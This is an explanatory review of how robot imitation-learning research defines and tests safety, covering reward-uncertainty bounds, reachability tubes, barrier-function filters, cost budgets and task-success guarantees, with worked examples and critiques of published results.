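After two recordings of the cup, about 153 of the 1,000 draws would give a loss of 0.6 and the rest a loss of 0. The 961st loss is 0.6, so the method flags the robot as one that may be doing badly, although its average loss is only 0.09. After the third recording, only about 17 draws would give a loss of 0.6, so the 961st loss is 0 and the robot passes.

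### How well the bound works

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 small simulated grids where the program had to infer the penalty for crossing different terrains. The true loss stayed within the 95 per cent value-at-risk bound 98 per cent of the time. The bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. An older type of bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what the new one achieved with one.

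In a second experiment, they used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. The demonstrator avoided other cars and changed lanes at random. For comparison, they calculated a simpler bound based on the largest difference between the policy and the demonstrator in how often each feature occurs, such as driving in a particular lane or colliding.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature differences | Value-at-risk bound |
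|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

By the simpler measure, the careful policy was the furthest from the demonstrator, because it kept to one lane and the demonstrator didn't. Even the policy that tried to hit cars was closer. The value-at-risk bound ranked all three policies correctly. This is good evidence that similarity to a demonstrator can be a poor guide to safety, and that inferring what the demonstrator wanted can do better. But the task was small and simulated, and the researchers had chosen its six features, including collision, beforehand. Without the collision feature, the method could not have inferred that collisions were bad.

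The result also depends on c, the assumed competence of the demonstrator. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random a fifth of the time but set c to 50, which assumes near-perfect competence, the bound was often below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well. They left how to choose c for a particular person to future work.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to video games by having the program learn from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing until the game timed out had the highest average predicted reward, 102.5, because it survived so long, but its actual score was 0. At the lowest 5 per cent of plausible rewards, its predicted value was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best ordinary policy, so the bound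 revealed that it was a poor policy.

The bound was less helpful in Breakout, where a policy that scored 401 had a much worse lower bound than one that never released the ball and scored 0 (−370 against 1.0). Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the data contained no evidence about such skilled play. After they added a ranked run of each policy to the data, the bounds put the policies in the correct order. A policy can therefore also get a worse bound because it is unlike the demonstrator, even when it performs better.

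### What an average can hide

V(π, R) is an average over runs, so it can hide a rare but severe accident. Suppose two robots each make 1,000 deliveries. One is slightly slow every time, for a loss of 0.1 per delivery. The other is perfect 999 times and once pours boiling water on someone, for a loss of 100. Both have an average loss of 0.1. Value at risk doesn't help here, because Brown and Niekum apply it to uncertainty about the reward, not to variation between runs. Even if the reward were known exactly, the two robots would get the same result.

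A quantile also doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. In the cup example, the robot passed after three recordings although 17 of the 1,000 draws still gave a loss of 0.6.

These faults can be fixed in principle. Brown and Niekum say their method works with any measure of loss that depends on a policy and a reward, and with other measures of risk. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* recommends risk-aware metrics where a single bad trial could cause injury, and average performance for measures such as the share of correctly manufactured items. A tester could, for example, compare the robot's worst 1 per cent of runs with the demonstrator's. But the tester would then have to decide how much worse a burn is than a late delivery, or trust the demonstrations to show this, even though they rarely include burns.

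### Careless demonstrators

An operator who always bumps the vase with the cup is a bad standard for safety. Under SafeDAgger's rule, a policy that copies the operator exactly counts as safe because its deviation is zero, while a policy that goes around the vase may count as unsafe. Zhang and Cho acknowledge that the reference policy limits how good a policy their method can learn.

In the performance bound, c allows for occasional careless mistakes, but habitual carelessness is harder to deal with. In the cup example, two close passes reduced the probability that closeness matters from 66 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The calculation gives the same result whether the operator didn't mind being close to the vase or was in a hurry. Ranking the demonstrations can help, because someone can put the careless runs at the bottom, but the safety judgement then comes from that person.

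Even a careful demonstrator doesn't guarantee a safe policy. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) warns that the dynamics of a learned movement may differ enough from those of the demonstration that the safety assessment needs repeating.

### Why use the demonstrator at all?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the expert's demonstrations are often the only evidence of what people want. Imitation learning relies on people being able to show what they can't specify, and the same applies to safety. For example, someone who can't list everything a household robot arm must not do can still show it how to carry a cup.

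There is also a mathematical argument for staying close. Let d be the largest difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's probabilities for any event that could happen during a run. Then for every possible accident,

P(accident | learner) ≤ P(accident | demonstrator) + d.

Defining safety as closeness to the demonstrator covers spills, broken vases and accidents that nobody has thought of, without having to list them. It requires the learner to match the demonstrator over whole runs, which is much more demanding than choosing similar actions in the demonstrated states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result that makes this more achievable than it sounds. Under suitable conditions on the class of policies, when the learner is trained by maximum likelihood (the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning), a squared measure of the distance between its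 whole runs and the demonstrator's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This limits the performance gap between them under an unknown reward.

The argument seems right, and it makes closeness a sensible default when the demonstrator is careful and nothing else is known. The argument is weakest for rare accidents. If the operator breaks a glass once in 1,000 runs and d is 0.01, the inequality allows the robot to do so once in about 91 runs, which is eleven times as often. That rate may be acceptable for spilt water, but it isn't for boiling water spilt near a child. We can't tell from the demonstrations how small d has to be in each case.

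A rule based on the demonstrator is probably more useful for deciding when to ask for help than for deciding whether a finished rollout was safe, because an unnecessary request for help takes only a little of a supervisor's time. But Ahmed and colleagues object that SafeDAgger is impractical for robots that work on their own because it needs online supervision. A household arm will often have no expert in the room.

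## Can safety be written as limits that the robot must not break?

If no expert will be present, a designer can set limits beforehand. The designer can list states that the robot must never enter, such as any state in which the arm touches the vase, or assign a cost to each bad event and cap the average cost of a run. Both methods require someone to decide which states or events are bad.

### Forbidden states and the states that lead to them

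The forbidden states make up the failure set. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, define it with a function l of the robot's state x:

L = {x : l(x) ≤ 0}.

For a robot among obstacles, l(x) can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, which reaches zero at contact. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft, the failure set contains every position at least 10 metres from the runway's centreline.

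A robot can be outside the failure set but unable to avoid entering it. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) = 0.25 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b is its maximum braking. At 0.2 metres from the wall it has not collided, but even at maximum braking it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second. That state is outside the failure set but inside its backward reachable tube.

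Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard way to calculate the tube, gives every state a value V(x). This is the lowest l that the robot will reach if it does all it can to stay away from failure. For the robot and the wall,

V = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall. At 0.2 m the value is −0.05, and at 0.3 m it is 0.05. The tube consists of the states where V is zero or less. For a robot that can also steer there is usually no such simple formula, so the program works backwards from the failure set. It gives each state the lower of two numbers: the state's own l, and the best value that the robot can still reach from there.

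The calculation also assumes the worst disturbances within bounds that the designer chooses. If a slippery floor can reduce the braking by 0.5, the worst-case stopping distance rises to 0.33 m and the tube grows. Two designers with the same robot and wall can therefore get different tubes because they expect different floors. Outside the tube, some available control always keeps the robot out of failure (control theorists call such a region control-invariant), but a learned policy may not choose it.

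### Braking before the last moment

A robot that waits until it reaches the edge of the tube has to brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function brings in the correction earlier. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, list three conditions for such a function h:

- h(s) ≥ 0 in every safe state s;
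- h(s) < 0 in every unsafe state;
- wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the policy's next state s′ satisfies (h(s′) − h(s))/Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

Δt is the length of a time step, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The last condition limits how fast h can fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and when h is zero, it can't fall at all.

For the robot and the wall, take h = d − v²/4, which is the value V from above, and α(h) = 2h. At a steady 1 metre per second, h falls by 1 every second. The condition allows this while h is at least 0.5, so the robot need not brake until it is 0.75 m from the wall. If it is still moving at that speed 0.5 m away, it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, and at 0.25 m it must brake fully. With α(h) = 10h, it could continue without braking until it was 0.35 m away. The choice of α therefore changes which actions are acceptable for the same wall.

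### Taking the expert to the edge

A careful expert rarely comes near the tube, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get away from it. SAFE-GIL produces such examples by pushing the robot towards danger while the expert is steering. At each step the program calculates d*(x), the disturbance that lowers V fastest, adds it to the expert's command π*(x), and sends the robot

π*(x) + d*(x).

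The recording contains only π*(x), the command the expert meant to give. If the expert steers straight ahead and the program adds a turn to push the robot towards a pillar, the recording shows "straight ahead" for that moment, followed by the expert's corrections as the pillar gets closer. The program picks the maximum size of the push at random each time, since a full push at every step could take the robot too close to the pillar. Ordinary behaviour cloning then fits a policy to the recordings.

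Ciftci and colleagues tried this first on a simulated wheeled robot. With pushes of up to 20 per cent of the robot's steering range, the resulting policy collided in 19 per cent of rollouts, and with pushes of up to 60 per cent, in 7 per cent. The safe rollouts scored about 6 per cent worse on the expert's own measure. Random pushes, which were not aimed at the obstacles, did not make the policy safer.

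In the taxiing task, the policy relied only on camera images. It left the runway in 66 per cent of rollouts when the pushes were limited to 10 per cent of the steering range, in 63 per cent when the limit was 30 per cent, and in 11 per cent when it was 50 per cent. Ciftci and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 per cent as the best compromise between safety and performance, but that would not have been enough here.

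They also had a person fly a small quadrotor between cylinders, then flew each learned policy five times in each of four layouts. Plain behaviour cloning collided in 11 of the 20 flights, and SAFE-GIL in none. This is good evidence of an improvement, but 20 flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent.

Calculating V on a grid becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables and requires equations for the robot's motion. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces the calculation with trials in a simulator. It first shows that, for robots whose motion changes in proportion to the command, a worst-case disturbance has the same effect as weaker controls. For example, brakes of 2 that could lose 0.5 are equivalent to reliable brakes of 1.5. The program then simulates hundreds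 of random command sequences for this weaker robot and averages those that stay furthest from failure. The first command in the averaged sequence points toward safety, so the program pushes the robot the opposite way.

Qiu and colleagues checked their pushes against the exact ones for a simple car and found a mean squared error of 0.19, which they call low. But their formula allows only two pushes in this test, +0.5 and −0.5, so if the error is in the same units, the two methods pushed in opposite directions in about 19 per cent of states.

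The approximate pushes still helped. A simulated quadrotor stayed safe in 73 per cent of 100 rollouts, against 41 per cent with behaviour cloning. A real quadrotor succeeded in 9 of 12 flights, against 3 of 12. On a racing track that the policies had not seen in training, a simulated car drove an average of 68 m before it crashed or completed the lap, compared with 49 m and 43 m after training with two kinds of random push.

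Some of the failures in these tests were not collisions. When the cloned quadrotor policy met an obstacle, it backed away correctly but kept flying backwards even after an opening appeared. In a test with a four-legged robot, Qiu and colleagues found that another imitation method, GAIL, often circled an obstacle or missed the goal when it had few demonstrations. Neither behaviour puts the robot in the failure set. A robot that never moves from a safe spot would satisfy the limit, so a tester who uses a failure set also needs to measure whether the robot does its job.

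### Overriding the policy at run time

A safety filter leaves the trained policy unchanged and checks its commands while the robot is running. The simplest version steps in only when the robot approaches the edge of the tube, and then replaces the policy's command with the safest one available.

Ciftci and colleagues added such a filter to their cloned policies. When the filter received the aircraft's exact position, the aircraft stayed on the runway, but the policy had not learned to return to the centreline. When the filter had to estimate the position from camera images, it made little difference, even after training on 10,000 extra images, because it intervened too little and too late.

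On the real quadrotor, the filter prevented all collisions in the easiest layout, but in a harder one it only reduced them from three in five flights to two in five. The filter used a model in which the quadrotor could change its tilt instantly, but the real one took a moment to respond. When the researchers replayed a failed intervention in a simulation without the delay, the quadrotor stayed safe. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only a robot that behaves like the model.

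How well a filter works also depends on the policy it is applied to. Qiu and colleagues trained a policy with pushes, and in the racing simulation it collided less often without a filter than the cloned policy did with one. The filter had trouble once the cloned policy had pointed the car at the kerb at high speed.

### Limits that users show or label

Writing l(x) by hand is easy for a wall but hard for a cup of coffee near somebody's face. SECURE, a method by Yang and colleagues, learns the barrier function from states that users mark as nearly dangerous, so that nobody has to demonstrate an actual burn. These states form a layer that the robot would have to cross before it could cause harm. To mark them, a user moves an arm to a distance that feels too close, or tilts the cup to an angle that seems too steep, while the robot holds still. A network then learns a function h that is positive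 in the demonstrated states and negative in the marked ones.

At run time, the program draws a batch of commands from the policy and uses a model of the robot to predict where each one leads. It discards commands that break the third barrier condition and averages the rest, so the robot still moves roughly as it would under the policy alone. If the average breaks the condition, the program uses the nearest command that meets it. If too few commands pass, it draws a new batch with more variation in the direction of the danger.

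Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that learns a reward from the demonstrations. Each cell in the accompanying table shows the success rate, followed by the share of rollouts in which something dangerous happened.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
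| Driving among 16 moving cars | 17.9% / 65.7% | 46.8% / 75.4% | 49.2% / 4.2% |
| Pushing a tall block without toppling it | 22.7% / 72.3% | 52.9% / 31.3% | 96.6% / 0% |
| Cutting food beside a person's arm | 70% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 90% / 0% |

The results from the cutting task come from only ten real episodes per method, but the difference between methods is large. The cloned policy finished the cut in seven episodes and ran into the person's arm in all ten.

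SECURE's barrier is still an approximation. In a simulation where the researchers knew which states were unsafe, the learned function classified 4.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. SECURE also reports strong performance with up to half of the training labels wrong. This is hard to explain, because flipping half of the labels at random leaves them with no information about which states are unsafe. Either the flips were not random or other parts of the method contributed to the good results.

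Twelve people also taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. One described a barrier trained on their own examples as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". When the barrier was trained on everybody's examples, one participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, and another found it too cautious. The ratings did not differ significantly, so it is unclear from this study whether personal barriers are better. Yang and colleagues claim only "empirical safety assurances", because users may demonstrate unsafe behaviour by mistake and may be unable to show every state they want the robot to avoid.

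Spilling is harder to describe than closeness because a few positions and speeds don't capture how water moves in a cup. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) propose latent safety filters for this kind of failure. They train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the numbers change with each action. A classifier learns from labelled examples which lists correspond to a failure, and the reachability calculation then runs inside the world model. In one test, the filter had to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. The designer no longer needs a formula for l, but somebody still has to label the failures, and the tube can only be as accurate as the world model's predictions.

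### A limit learned from another robot

Designers could also try to infer the forbidden states from safe demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues showed that such demonstrations can't distinguish a failure set from its backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. They also proved that, under ideal conditions, one common method recovers exactly the tube.

The method first trains a learner with no restrictions, then fits a classifier that separates the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits. The best possible classifier is

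c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits state s. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so there the denominator is zero and c is infinite, which marks the state as forbidden. Everywhere else c is finite, provided that the demonstrator visits every state from which escape is still possible. Real demonstrators don't do that. After ten trips past a vase, most of the safe states remain unvisited, and a perfect classifier would forbid those as well.

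To test the theorem without ideal conditions, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to get round a circular obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for each. Both cruised at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car could change its speed by 1.5, enough to reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance could push it, so its tube was little larger than the obstacle. The other car could change its speed by only 0.7, and its tube was noticeably larger. The constraint learned for each car resembled that car's tube. Earlier researchers had mostly used agile robots, which may be why they thought they were learning the obstacle itself.

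A constraint learned from one robot can be too strict or too loose for a robot with different brakes. Suppose the constraint comes from the robot that brakes at 2 m/s², which has to start braking 0.25 m from the wall when moving at 1 m/s. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only half that distance, so the constraint rules out some positions that are safe for it. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m, so a filter that waits until 0.25 m will intervene too late.

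The weak-braked robot can still be safe if its planner accounts for its brakes and treats the old tube as a region to avoid, because it will then start braking early enough. Qadri and colleagues analyse only this arrangement, so they demonstrate excessive caution rather than collisions. As future work, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid, which should come close to the failure set.

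### A budget for bad events

A failure set that includes both spills and burns forbids a spilt drop as strictly as a scalded hand. A constrained Markov decision process allows the designer to weigh them differently. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, give the usual definition. A policy π is acceptable if

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b,

where c is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, b is the budget, and E is the average over the policy's runs. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. The best policy is the acceptable one with the highest expected reward.

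The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision that has a cost of 1 at the start of a run counts as only about 0.13 at step 200. A robot that collides at that point in 30 per cent of its runs would still be within a budget of 0.05. Discounting is mathematically convenient but hard to justify for safety, since breaking a vase is as bad at the end of the ten-second carry as at the beginning.

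Somebody also has to specify c. In a simulator, a programmer can set c to 1 for every step in which the robot touches something. With real recordings, people can often tell that a whole run went badly but may not know which moments were dangerous. A car accident report, for example, shows that a drive went badly but doesn't give a value of c for each movement of the steering wheel.

### Learning the cost from bad runs

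SafeMIL starts with a small collection of runs that somebody has marked as bad and a larger unlabelled collection that mixes good and bad ones. The program repeatedly draws K runs from each collection and adjusts its estimate of c so that the group of bad runs has a higher average total cost than the mixed group. Groups are more reliable than single runs. If a share q of the unlabelled runs is good, a mixed group contains at least one good run with probability

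1 − (1 − q)^K.

With q = 0.2, that is 20 per cent for a single run and 83 per cent for a group of eight. The program then imitates the unlabelled runs, weighting each one by exp(−C/β), where C is the run's estimated total cost and β determines how quickly the weight falls as C rises. Runs with a high estimated cost therefore have little influence on the policy.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow the unlabelled runs to have any level of cost. They estimate c in a similar way and use it to train Q, an estimate of the total future cost. The policy then minimises

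−E[log π(a | s)] + w · E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))].

The first term is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, and the second is a penalty for actions that lead to high costs from the start state s₀. The program raises the weight w when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones and lowers it when their estimated cost is lower.

OSIL's problem statement includes the budget b, but its final loss does not. Training makes high-cost behaviour less likely without requiring the expected cost to stay below a set limit. SafeMIL's weights don't use a budget either. A budget would be hard to set for either method, because both learn costs from comparisons and the units are arbitrary. An estimated cost of 0.05, for example, doesn't correspond to any known number of collisions.

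Burnwal and colleagues tested both methods on six simulated tasks. In three, a walking or swimming robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three, a robot had to navigate around hazards. They report that SafeMIL's median safety performance was 3.7 times better than the best alternative's, and that OSIL outperformed its best alternative by nearly 2.8 times. SafeMIL's lead was clearest in the speed-limit tasks. In the navigation tasks, it was ahead in one and roughly level with the other methods in two, though another method had lower costs in one of those two.

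These tests gave the methods accurate labels. For SafeMIL, the researchers took the bad runs from the quarter with the highest true cost. The simulator had recorded this cost, and the researchers hid it from the learner. People who label real runs will make more mistakes and may disagree about what was bad. The number of bad runs matters too. On one navigation task, OSIL's safety declined gradually as the researchers reduced the bad runs from 50 to 5, although it remained ahead of the alternatives.

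*SafeVLA* (2025) applies a budget to a vision-language-action model. Its designers specify the costs themselves, and after imitation learning they train the policy further by trial and error in a simulator. Constrained reinforcement learning of this kind typically maximises

J_reward − λ(J_cost − b),

where each J is an average total over runs and λ is the price of exceeding the budget. While the cost is above b, the program raises λ, which makes violations more expensive. When the cost falls below b, λ falls too, and the policy can concentrate on the task.

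*SafeVLA* reports a cumulative cost 83.58 per cent lower than that of the leading earlier method, and a slightly higher success rate, on long tasks that combined moving around with handling objects. This shows that a policy can become much safer without finishing fewer tasks. Whether the remaining cost is acceptable depends on the budget and on which events the designers chose to count as costs.

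### Soft, probabilistic and hard limits

Suppose a robot has a 2 per cent chance of a collision in each run, each collision has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. Its expected cost per run is 0.02, which is within a budget of 0.05. But it will collide about 20 times in 1,000 runs, and a single collision makes it unsafe under a rule that it must never collide.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of constraint that help to order these definitions. A soft constraint only encourages safe behaviour, such as through a penalty or a limit on expected cost. A probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability, and a hard constraint must always hold. The accompanying table applies each level to the robot that collides in 2 per cent of its runs.

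| Level | Example | What somebody has to specify | Does the robot pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Expected cost of at most 0.05 | The cost of each event and a budget or penalty | Yes |
| Probabilistic | No collision in at least 95% (or 99%) of runs | The forbidden states, the probability, and the conditions under which it applies | Yes at 95%, no at 99% |
| Hard | No collision under any disturbance within the stated bounds | The forbidden states, a model of the robot, and the bounds | No |

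A soft limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a collision, but how tightly depends on the cost assigned to each collision. If every collision has a cost of at least 1 and there is no discounting, an expected cost of 0.05 or less guarantees that at most 5 per cent of runs include a collision. But if a light bump has a cost of only 0.1, the same limit allows one in up to half of all runs. A probability limit, however, ignores severity. A 2 per cent chance of scratching a table and a 2 per cent chance of scalding a child both satisfy a 95 per cent requirement.

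The levels also require different evidence. A tester who sees 59 rollouts without a collision can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 collision-free rollouts. No number of rollouts can show that the rate is zero, so a hard limit requires a proof. That proof depends on a model of the robot, which imitation learning often lacks.

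A researcher can also state a hard limit and then use a method that provides only soft protection. SAFE-GIL begins with a set of states that the robot must never enter, but its training only makes the robot less likely to enter them. One of its policies still collided in 7 per cent of rollouts. When researchers claim that a policy "avoids the failure set", readers therefore need to know whether the claim is based on a proof or on collision counts.

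Hard limits are probably the most responsible choice when a robot holds a knife near someone's arm, but they work less well for minor harms. If a designer puts every spilt drop in the failure set, the robot may have no permitted way to carry a full cup. The designer then has to either allow some spilling, which means choosing an amount or a probability, or accept that the robot won't do the task.

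## Is a policy safe if it reliably finishes the task it was taught?

A designer who can't decide how much spilling to allow could instead ask whether the robot will reliably do its job. In May 2026, researchers at the University of New Hampshire released two papers that define safety this way. One proposes the execution guarantee, and the other, TAIL-Safe, proposes a similar property called task success assurance. Neither property requires a list of forbidden states or a limit on bad events.

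Ahmed and colleagues call the execution guarantee a "fundamental safety assurance that all IL policies need to offer". A developer who doesn't know what an owner will consider harmful can still find out where the policy works and keep the robot there. Ahmed and Begum add that a policy without this assurance should not run at all. They write that a robot with it would never break a glass by failing to grasp it.

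### The execution guarantee

A policy has an execution guarantee from a set of states S if, whenever it starts in S, it achieves its maximum attainable success rate. In practice the maximum is the best rate that testers have observed, usually under conditions like those of the demonstrations. Ahmed and colleagues then write the guarantee as a formula, with x(t) for the robot's state at time t and G for the set of states in which the task is complete:

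if x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, then x(t′) ∈ G for some t′ > 0.

The definition and the formula set different requirements. Suppose a policy delivers the cup in at most 70 per cent of rollouts. It meets the definition wherever it maintains that 70 per cent success rate, but it meets the formula only if every rollout that stays in S reaches the table.

The definition also compares a policy only with itself. A policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from everywhere in a kitchen has the guarantee for the whole kitchen. If more training raises its success rate to 95 per cent in one half of the kitchen but not the other, the guarantee then covers only the better half, even though the policy has not got worse anywhere.

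### Building the set from demonstrations

The policy can usually succeed from states outside the recordings, so S can include more than the recorded states. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the policy will work wherever the object needed for the task is visible and looks familiar, and they score visibility and familiarity separately.

The visibility score depends on where the object appears in the camera image:

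FOV(x) = exp(−r²/σ²),

where r is the object's distance from the centre of the image and σ sets how quickly the score falls. If σ is 200 pixels, an object 100 pixels from the centre scores 0.78 and one 300 pixels away scores 0.11. An object outside the image scores 0.

To score familiarity, the program has to know what the camera would see from places the robot never visited. It builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from the demonstration images by Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. The policy's own vision network turns each drawn image into 512 numbers, and the recognisability score is

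RECOG(x) = exp(−D²/2).

D is the Mahalanobis distance between those numbers and their average over the demonstrations. A difference adds more to D if the demonstration images vary little in that direction.

The program samples many states around the recorded paths, multiplies the two scores to get h(x), and keeps the states where h(x) ≥ 0. But both scores lie between 0 and 1, so h(x) is never negative, and the rule keeps every sampled state, even one from which the object is out of sight. Ahmed and colleagues write that states failing either test get a negative h. That would require subtracting a threshold, which would determine how large the safe set is, but the printed formula doesn't include one.

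It would also be hard to choose. D² has a mean of about 512 over the images used to calculate the average, because each of the 512 dimensions contributes about 1. A typical demonstration image would therefore score about exp(−256), or 10⁻¹¹¹, but according to the paper, familiar views should score near 1. The paper's code may rescale the distance.

Another filter removes states in which the gripper is too close to the table, too far from the object or tilted too much. The program sets these margins from the demonstrations. The table rule is an ordinary collision limit, so even this method excludes one outcome that a designer chose to rule out.

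### Nagumo's condition and the recovery controller

To keep the robot inside S, Ahmed and colleagues use a result that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. A system stays in a set if its velocity never points out of the set at the edge. When h is positive inside S and zero on its edge, the condition is

∇h(x) · ẋ ≥ 0 at every point of the edge,

where ẋ is the velocity and ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. A set is control-invariant if the robot always has a command available that meets this condition.

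The recovery controller looks for the command u that differs least from the policy's own command while limiting how fast h can fall. Barrier functions usually express this limit as

∇h(x) · u ≥ −αh(x),

with α a positive constant, so h can't fall at all at the edge.

But the paper prints the constraint as ∇h(x) · u ≤ αh(x), both in the text and in the algorithm. This version would let the gripper leave S at any speed and, at the edge, would forbid only movement back inside, which contradicts Nagumo's condition. A minus sign in front of ∇h would correct it. Since recovery improved the results, the error is probably only in the printed formula.

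More seriously, the argument that S is control-invariant assumes that the arm can move in any direction at any moment. An arm like that can also stand still, so it can remain in any set, including one from which the policy always fails. Invariance was informative for the robot heading towards a wall because its brakes were limited. Here it provides no evidence that the policy works inside S. That claim depends entirely on the assumption about visible and familiar objects.

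### Tests on a Franka arm

Ahmed and colleagues tested two diffusion policies, a standard one and a variant called Crossway Diffusion. In simulation, a Franka arm had to lift an object. The real Franka arm had to pick up a coloured sweet and drop it in a white bin. The cluttered version of each task added distracting objects, one in simulation and three on the real table. The table below gives the range of success rates over three batches of rollouts, first for the policy alone, then with the recovery controller.

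| Setting | Policy | Clean scene | Cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Crossway | 91–93% → 100% | 48–52% → 78–80% |
| Simulated | Standard | 40–70% → 98–99% | 75–80% → 92–93% |
| Real | Crossway | 55–62% → 85–87% | 50–60% → 82–84% |
| Real | Standard | 65–70% → 84–85% | 65–70% → 86% |

Recovery also helped when the researchers disturbed the robot. In the hardest test on the real arm, they started the Crossway policy from unfamiliar positions, disturbed the arm during the run and put new objects in the scene. The policy succeeded in 42 per cent of rollouts without recovery and 84 per cent with it.

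The real-robot batches are 20, 30 and 50 rollouts in the paper's text, but 60, 100 and 120 in the column headings. Neither set fits every printed success rate, because 30 rollouts can't produce a rate of 0.62 and 60 can't produce 0.84, even after rounding. In the clean simulation, the standard policy succeeded in 40 per cent of 60 rollouts and 70 per cent of 100, a difference too large to plausibly be chance if the conditions were the same. The gains from recovery are large and occur in every row, so these problems probably don't overturn the main result, but they make the exact figures hard to rely on.

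Ahmed and colleagues use the policy's best success rate without recovery as the reference, and consider the execution guarantee confirmed if the rate with recovery matches or exceeds it. But in the clean simulation, recovery raised the standard policy's rate from at most 70 per cent to 99. Either 70 per cent wasn't the maximum attainable, or the guarantee applies to a new system, the policy combined with the controller, whose maximum is unknown.

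The real-robot results also count against the formula. About 15 per cent of runs with recovery failed. Ahmed and colleagues report that recovery kept the robot entirely within S in the rollouts they illustrate. If the failed runs also stayed within S, they did so without reaching the goal, so the formula is false for this S.

For example, an arm that hovers above the sweet, with the sweet in the middle of the image, keeps a high visibility score and a familiar view, so it stays in S without ever picking anything up. The paper's stated limitations include not accounting for whether a grasp is feasible, which TAIL-Safe is designed to address.

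### How TAIL-Safe works

Ahmed and Begum define task success assurance as a yes-or-no property, which holds if the robot will execute the task "the way it was learned from demonstrations". They score each state and proposed action on three criteria: visibility, recognisability and graspability. The first two are similar to before. Graspability measures how close the action would bring the gripper to a position from which it could hold the object well.

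A small network called WeightNet combines the scores:

h(s, a) = w₁ · visibility + w₂ · recognisability + w₃ · graspability − τ.

Visibility has the largest weight while the arm approaches, but graspability has the largest weight at the moment of grasping, because the gripper then unavoidably blocks the camera's view. The program also learns the threshold τ, which allows negative values and so removes the problem with the earlier product.

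An action can look fine now and still lead to failure later. TAIL-Safe therefore learns a value Q by passing the lowest future score backwards through each run:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = min( h(sₜ, aₜ), γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ).

The last step of a run gets +1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. Suppose the remaining scores of a successful run are 0.3, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5. Their sum is 1, so a method that added them would rate the run as safe. With γ = 0.99, Q for the first action is about −0.196, because Q is the lowest discounted score, which here comes from the −0.2 two steps later. Discounting brings a distant failure closer to zero but can't make it positive. A failure 100 steps ahead still gives −0.37, whereas the discounted cost budgets used in constrained decision problems can permit a late collision.

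To collect failures without risking a real robot arm, Ahmed and Begum build a digital twin of the workspace, again with Gaussian splatting. They spend five minutes taking 100 photographs and about fifteen more turning them into the twin. In the twin they move objects by up to 5 cm, rotate them by up to 30 degrees and add noise. This gives about 500 rollouts per task, of which about 40 per cent fail.

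When the real robot runs, the policy's action goes ahead if Q is zero or more. If Q is negative, the program changes the action by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises Q fastest:

a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖.

The method keeps the result within the arm's limits and repeats the step until Q is no longer negative, up to ten times, with an average of 2.3 steps. Q needs a clear slope for the direction to be useful, so training makes it peak at actions from successful runs and fall away on all sides. With this shaping and a limit on how steep Q can be, recovery worked from all 200 unsafe states tested, compared with 20 per cent of them without either.

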